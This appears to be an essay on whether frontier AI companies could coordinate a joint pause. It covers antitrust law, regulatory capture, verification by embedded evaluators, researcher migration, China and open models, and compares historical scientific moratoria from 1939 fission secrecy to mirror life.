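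Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that American regulators issued a policy in 2014 that gives companies some assurance that they can share technical information about cyberattacks with competitors without violating antitrust law. The policy doesn't clearly cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. American law also lets competitors lobby together for a law that would restrict them all, so they can ask Congress to order a stop even if they can't arrange one themselves.

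Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer commit to pausing on its own, without discussing it with the others. A developer that finds a danger could tell its rivals about it without mentioning any plan to pause. An auditor could tell them instead, although courts may treat a go-between as part of an illegal deal.

This advice is hard to reconcile with what a stag hunt requires. A more precise statement of what a company would halt, when and with whom does more to reassure its rivals, but it also looks more like an offer to collude.

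On September 21, nine days after Amodei's first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. Even an unproven claim of this kind can make company lawyers cautious.

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators tried to add an AI exemption to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The reaction was mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the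 big companies from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. He is probably right about sharing test results, but his argument is weaker for a joint stop because a stop restricts what companies make. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether slowing new capabilities counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

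The companies could ask the Justice Department whether antitrust law would allow a joint halt. The department has a procedure for reviewing business plans before companies carry them out, and Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Submitting a written plan for a 60-day halt to training runs above a certain size would be a good test of whether the law is the real obstacle.

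### The suspicion of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, accuses Amodei of something like this. He argues that rules for companies with many lawyers would let those companies keep newcomers out, and that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, criticized Amodei on other grounds, saying that he has no business running Anthropic if he really believes frontier AI could end humanity.

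Amodei writes that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture even when it argues for well-considered rules. His principles would apply to companies at or near the frontier, including Anthropic. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new rules. States would be free to pass stricter laws in most areas of AI safety under his proposal.

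The accusation fits some of his proposals better than others. Audits and evaluators would take a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. But the waiting period would hurt the company with the newest model most, so it is a poor way to protect a leader. One critic on social media made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic wanted its competitors to wait while it caught up.

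If a company profits from a joint stop, its rivals have more reason to believe that it will comply, so a selfish motive wouldn't necessarily make the stop less stable. The public would still have reason to worry about paying more for AI, or about companies extending the stop after the danger has passed.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

Rivals can try a new model the day a company releases it, but they can't tell a company that has stopped training from one that is training in secret. Both release nothing new and can keep selling their existing models, so outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's delay.

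What inspectors would have to look for depends on which work the companies agree to halt.

| Work halted | What could reveal it | How a company might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | The product itself | Hardly possible |
| Large training runs | Thousands of chips busy with one computation for weeks | Divide the work, or use chips elsewhere |
| Capability research | Experiment records and staff assignments | Describe it as safety research |
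| AI systems doing AI research | Records of what the models are working on | Run it on the same chips that serve customers |

A pact to halt large training runs is easier to check than one that bars AI systems from doing AI research, although the second may matter more as the systems improve. Some safety work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also makes models more useful, so even an honest company could get ahead during a pause. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work and capping any gain in capability.

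One proposal is for cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to cut off any developer that breaks a pause. That would work for a developer that rents its chips, but not for Google, which owns data centres and would have to cut itself off. Inspectors can also compare digital fingerprints of the model they tested and the model on sale. A match shows that the two are the same, but the company could still be training another model.

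Inspections don't have to catch everything. Suppose a company is 70% sure that its only rival has stopped, and an inspector would find 60% of hidden training runs. If the inspector finds nothing, the company can be 85% sure. With the payoffs used earlier, a company that puts the doom probability at 12% needs to be 81% sure that a single rival has stopped, so this inspection is enough. If it has four rivals, it needs to be 95% sure of each, and the inspectors would have to find 88% of hidden runs. The calculation assumes that the company trusts the inspectors and that they work quickly, since finding a training run six months after it began may be too late.

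Embedded evaluators are the most promising way to check that a company has stopped, because they can talk to the staff and see what they are working on. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pacing and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, agreed in October to assess Anthropic, and OpenAI made a similar commitment to admit evaluators.

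Evaluators have received less access than was promised. Mowshowitz writes that they aren't getting everything an employee would, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. According to Freedom Bunker, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

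A joint stop might need less disclosure than that, because rivals only have to know whether Anthropic is training a model, not how. On the same day every week, evaluators at each company could publish a short statement of whether it is training one, without revealing any methods. If the statements were public, every company would see them and know that the others had too. But the evaluators would need the right to publish without the company's permission, because otherwise a company that broke its promise to stop could block the report that showed it.

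On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could still be useful because it covers most of the American frontier developers, and if the companies later agreed to stop, auditors already in place could check that they had.

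### Researchers who move

A company that stops can lose researchers to one that hasn't. Suppose four companies with 1,000 capability researchers each join a stop, and a fifth with 500 refuses. If a tenth of the idle researchers move to the fifth company, it grows from 500 to 900 researchers and learns much of what its rivals know, so the stop strengthens the company that refused to join.

The companies can't simply promise not to hire from each other. In 2010 Apple, Google and four other technology companies settled a US government case over agreements not to recruit each other's staff. California, where most of the American developers are based, also makes it very hard to stop employees from joining a competitor.

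It is easier to give researchers a reason to stay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, to safety and related work, and it is moving more than 100 others. During a joint stop, the companies could do the same on a larger scale and keep paying full salaries. Some researchers would still leave because they wanted to build the next model, and a holdout would most like to hire them. They would have nowhere to go if every frontier developer stopped, so even a single holdout does more damage than its size suggests by giving them a place to continue.

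### China and open models

American companies could meet every condition described so far and still face competition from developers in China. Alaga and Schuett argued in 2023 that this worry was overblown. They reasoned that American pauses would probably be short, that export controls made it hard for Chinese companies to get the best chips, and that fear of the Communist Party discouraged those companies from building the most powerful language models.

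The last reason has become less convincing. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese developers released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November. Amodei estimates that the American frontier developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese companies kept going, a six-week stop would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and a year-long stop would use up all of it.

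Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to chips. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, so he doesn't consider China a strong reason to reject a pause. But export controls may make Chinese leaders suspect that a joint stop is another attempt to keep them behind. They would have more reason to join if the stop froze the most advanced American developers first, or if it ended with both countries sharing what they had learned about safety.

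After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, which Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Such a channel lets one government warn the other about a runaway system, but neither can use it to see what is happening in the other's data centres. For a joint stop, they would also need to agree on inspections, and both would worry about spies.

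Many Chinese developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and modify the model, and nobody can recall it. Alaga and Schuett therefore say that developers who join a pausing scheme shouldn't publish the weights of frontier models. Even if a stop prevents the next model, people can keep improving the ones they have already downloaded. If open models become good enough to do AI research, a joint stop would have to cover everyone who owns enough chips to run them, not just a handful of companies.

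## Have scientists ever stopped together before?

Scientists have acted together several times to try to hold back dangerous work. In 1939 physicists tried to keep discoveries about uranium from Nazi Germany. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and some bird flu experiments in 2012, and since 2024 they have warned one another not to build mirror-image bacteria. In the mid-1980s thousands of American physicists and other scientists refused money for missile defence.

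In each of these cases, people had to decide whether to give something up without being sure what others would do. We can therefore ask the same questions about each one: how many people had to agree, how they learned that others had agreed, what someone could gain by breaking the agreement, who could enforce the restraint, and how it ended. None of the cases exactly matches a joint stop by AI companies. The uranium physicists withheld results but carried on with the research, and the missile-defence pledge bound only its signatories.

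### Uranium in 1939

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split may release more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Scientists discovered this splitting, called fission, in December 1938, but the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had already been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. Whether a bomb was possible depended partly on how many neutrons each split released. The historian Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that only two groups were then doing the experiment that could reveal that number. Frédéric Joliot led one in Paris, and the other was at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked.

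On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to keep results about neutrons from fission out of print, and that he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

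The Columbia group had found the same thing and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay its papers. Fermi disliked secrecy but had accepted the majority's wish. Once the French paper appeared, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He also argued that if the Columbia group stayed silent, Joliot would have to do the same, since they could read his results but he couldn't read theirs. Irving's proposal that one AI company pause first to bring in the others relies on a similar hope.

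Szilard and his friends then recruited quickly. Leading British physicists promised support, and so did a group in Washington that was also studying fission. Niels Bohr agreed, though he doubted that the secret could be kept. Under the plan, authors would still submit papers to journals to record who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. By early April the plan needed little more than the consent of the French.

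The French called the proposal very reasonable but too late. Joliot believed in open science, and his group thought that a bomb was many years away. They also wanted to publish first, partly to attract money for nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which a single publication would spoil. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community were promoting it. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

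A news release added to their doubts by wrongly suggesting that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery. That group had seen only a few neutrons that appear after fission and can't sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable, but Joliot published anyway.

On April 22 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5. The French group's decision to publish ended the restraint of all the others, including Columbia, which released its own papers. According to Weart, the French results led to official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

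### Why secrecy worked in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. Szilard held back one of his papers and pressed colleagues to do the same. When Fermi found that carbon absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor, Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but an administrator at Columbia later persuaded him to withhold the measurement.

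German physicists then got the carbon measurement wrong. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard's efforts, concludes more cautiously that he probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons.

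In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published research that was a step toward plutonium without seeing its connection to a bomb, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, who chaired a small committee at the National Research Council, was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send his committee any paper on fission before printing it. The committee would circulate sensitive papers privately and eventually publish them with their original dates, so that the authors kept the credit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled what American journals published about fission, without any government involvement.

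Breit had an easier time than Szilard persuading physicists to withhold papers. France was falling to the Germans, and physicists who would have rejected censorship six months earlier now accepted it. He also didn't need cooperation from Paris, because French, British and German laboratories had already stopped publishing because of the war. Most importantly, he could work through a few editors, so a physicist who withheld a paper no longer had to worry that a rival would publish the same result next month.

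But the research itself continued and led to the Manhattan Project, which Rotblat later left. AI companies could similarly agree to stop publishing their methods and still race each other in private.

### Altered genes in 1974

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species to make what they called recombinant DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a 2025 history of the technique, describes biologists' fear that genes causing cancer or drug resistance might cross between species and escape from the laboratory.

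In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg brought together a small group at MIT that included James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure. They wrote a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments until an international conference could assess the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The letter appeared in both *Science* and *Nature*, so anyone in the field could see it and know that rivals had seen it too.

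*Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, from the National Library of Medicine, reports that many scientists protested but everyone observed the pause. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a safer claim is that no violation is known. A biologist who secretly did one of the experiments would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have revealed the violation.

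Commercial interest in the technique was growing, but Genentech, the first big company built on it, was not founded until 1976. If Berg had sought a pause a few years later, he would have had to persuade investors as well as professors.

The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, about seven months after the letter. It drew 150 scientists according to the National Library of Medicine, or 134 according to Time. They agreed on precautions that let most of the work resume, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued official rules.

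The historian Luis Campos calls Asilomar, often cited as a model of scientists governing themselves, "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and Campos says the participants began to set guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. But they had a meeting at which to settle the argument, and those who had paused knew roughly when it would happen.

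### Refusing missile-defence money

In the mid-1980s President Reagan wanted to develop weapons, many of them in space, that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The program was officially named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but most people called it Star Wars. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started petitions against it in 1985. Signers promised not to seek or accept SDI money.

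By that October the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). The number of signers passed 6,500 in 1986. John Kogut, who helped start the Illinois petition, later counted nearly 7,000 in more than 110 departments. He reports in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that they included more than 3,800 senior faculty members and almost 60% of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments.

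This is a far higher share than the 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the July letter, and the physicists promised more. Some expected to suffer for it. One assistant professor told The Press that military research was "where the money is these days" (*Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, 1985). Others probably gave up very little, because SDI would never have funded their kind of physics.

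The signers also had evidence that their opposition to SDI was common among physicists. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, hired a polling company to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Physics Today (1986) reports that the members opposed the programme by nearly two to one. A similar poll of AI company staff could show whether the people who sign letters are typical of their colleagues.

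Yet there is little sign that the pledge stopped the research. The government's recruiting drive in 1985 had quickly drawn about 3,000 inquiries from scientists, so it had other people to choose from. Much of the work was in government laboratories and defence companies, which the campus pledge didn't cover. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that both supporters and opponents expected the work to go on. The programme lasted until 1993. It is unclear how much of the refused money went to other researchers, or how much better the signers would have been at the work.

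The American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* points out that the physicists could have refused the money quietly if that had been all they wanted. They signed publicly because they also wanted to persuade voters and Congress that the programme was a mistake. Opponents hoped this would slow its funding, but the pledge's effect on Congress is hard to separate from that of other criticism of SDI.

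The pledge required no trust between signers, since each promised to refuse the money whatever the others did. That made it easy to join, but also easy to work around by funding scientists who hadn't signed. A conditional pledge among AI researchers would not ask anyone to stop alone, but it could fail in the same way if the company had enough applicants to replace the people who walked out.

### Bird flu in 2012

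H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can kill people but doesn't spread easily among them. Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found mutations that let it spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus might escape or that someone might use the results to make a weapon.

In January 2012, flu researchers from around the world announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013), in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*, say they wanted time to explain the benefits and precautions, and to let governments review their rules. Fouchier and Kawaoka, who led the two groups that had caused the alarm, both took part. They had already done the disputed experiments, which may have made it easier for them to wait.

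The pause lasted a year, until 40 of the scientists ended it with another public letter on January 23, 2013, as CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports. But they told researchers not to restart in countries that hadn't yet decided on conditions for the work. The United States was one of those countries, according to HealthDay's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume* (2013), so American laboratories had to keep waiting.

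Researchers who ignored the pause could have got ahead of their rivals, but they would have risked offending the agencies that funded their work. The heads of NIH and its infectious disease institute, which fund such research, publicly praised the pause.

In July 2026 the US government went much further and banned federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which covers some experiments to make viruses or other agents more harmful. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes microbiologists who say the ban will make it harder to prepare for outbreaks, a dispute the researchers' own pause had not settled.

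### Bacteria that nobody has built

Many molecules in living things have a "handedness", like a left or right glove. Almost all proteins on Earth are built from left-handed parts, and DNA twists to the right. *Mirror life* would be an organism made of the mirror-image versions of these molecules. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria might be unable to infect a mirror bacterium, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. If a mirror bacterium escaped, it could cause unstoppable infections in people, animals and plants.

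Chemists raised this danger in 1992, but mirror bacteria still became a favourite when about 30 biologists and ethicists met in Virginia in 2019 to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells, told Ornes that everybody there thought the idea was cool, and that nobody there was an immunologist or an expert on infectious disease. The foundation put $4 million into the research, and funders in China and Europe supported related projects.

 

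The doubts started with Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies biosecurity and who grew alarmed when he looked into the risks. In February 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked leading ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in his reasoning, but they couldn't. A growing group, including people who had planned to build mirror cells, then spent months trying to disprove the danger.

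In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that some of them had previously worked toward making such bacteria, and that hundreds of scientists and other experts have since supported the call for safeguards. The 38 scientists don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

The proposal for a conditional pledge among AI researchers called this a moratorium, but *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found in February that no major scientific body had declared one. Several American funders had refused to pay for work on mirror organisms, and a UNESCO committee had recommended a global moratorium. The US funding ban of July 2026 also covers their creation, but it applies only to federal money. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports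 that no binding global ban exists.

Scientists still disagree about which earlier steps to stop. Much of the argument is about mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Kate Adamala, who once shared a grant to explore mirror life, would stop short of making them. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules in China, wants to develop them because they could help produce medicines. Others doubt the danger. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin said that some antibiotics should still work and that drug-resistant germs are probably a greater threat.

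Even scientists who doubt the danger have little reason to build a mirror bacterium soon. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that one is ten to 30 years away, and most of the medical benefits come from mirror molecules, which researchers can make without the bacterium. This restraint may therefore have depended more on persuading scientists of the danger than on assuring them that others would stop too. A biologist who thinks a mirror bacterium could kill everyone doesn't want to make one first, whatever other laboratories do.

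### How AI development compares

The table separates the two attempts to keep fission results secret, because they ended so differently.

| Case | Who had to agree | How they learned that others had | Gain from breaking ranks | Who could enforce it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two leading groups and several others | Private letters and cables | Credit and money for nuclear power | Nobody | Weeks, until the French published |
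| Fission, 1940 | American journal editors and authors | Letters from Breit's committee | Earlier credit | Editors | Until wartime government secrecy took over |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Laboratories using a new technique | A letter in two leading journals | Earlier results | Nobody formally | About seven months, until Asilomar |
| Missile defence, 1985 | Each signer alone | Public signature counts | Research grants | Nobody | No fixed end; the programme continued |
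| H5N1, 2012 | A few dozen researchers | A public joint letter | A head start on rivals | Funders and governments | A year, and longer in the United States |
| Mirror life, from 2024 | The few groups pursuing it | A signed article and meetings | Scientific fame | Funders, in part | Still holding in 2026 |

Restraint held where few groups could do the work. AI development is partly similar, since only a handful of companies can train frontier models, but Chinese developers and open models are adding to the number of people whose restraint would matter. The fission case shows that having few groups isn't enough, since one group in Paris could make the plan fail.

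In 1974, 2012 and 2024, leaders of the field publicly called for restraint, and some of them would have had to give up their own experiments. Amodei and more than a thousand employees came close to this in AI when they signed the July letter, but they asked for the means to slow down and didn't set a date to stop. A letter from the heads of the leading companies, naming the work they would halt together, would be much more like Berg's 1974 letter.

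Funders and journals have much less control over AI developers. Breit could rely on editors, and flu researchers needed grants, but AI companies fund their research with sales and investors' money, and they can use a new method without publishing it. The nearest substitute is control over computing power, which a government could restrict through chipmakers and data centres.

The gains from ignoring a joint stop differ even more. A biologist who ignored the 1974 letter might have published a paper a few months early, but an AI company that kept training while its rivals stopped could win customers worth billions of dollars, and perhaps a decisive lead. The company could also use the new model internally before anyone found out, whereas a biologist had to publish to get any credit.

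Mirror life is also unusually easy to give up because researchers can make the useful molecules without making the dangerous organism. In AI, the same model may write software for customers and find security flaws for an attacker. A joint stop would therefore require AI companies to give up useful products, which the mirror-life researchers never had to do.

These comparisons suggest what to look for, but five hand-picked cases can't show what makes a stop succeed. The favourable features tend to appear together, so we can't tell which mattered. For example, the 1974 pause had few laboratories, famous leaders and small gains from defecting, and it might have held with only two of the three.

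Famous cases are also a biased sample, because moratoria that never form leave few records. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about his warnings, and no agreement followed. We know about the proposal because historians kept Szilard's papers, but few people who fail to start a moratorium have their letters studied.
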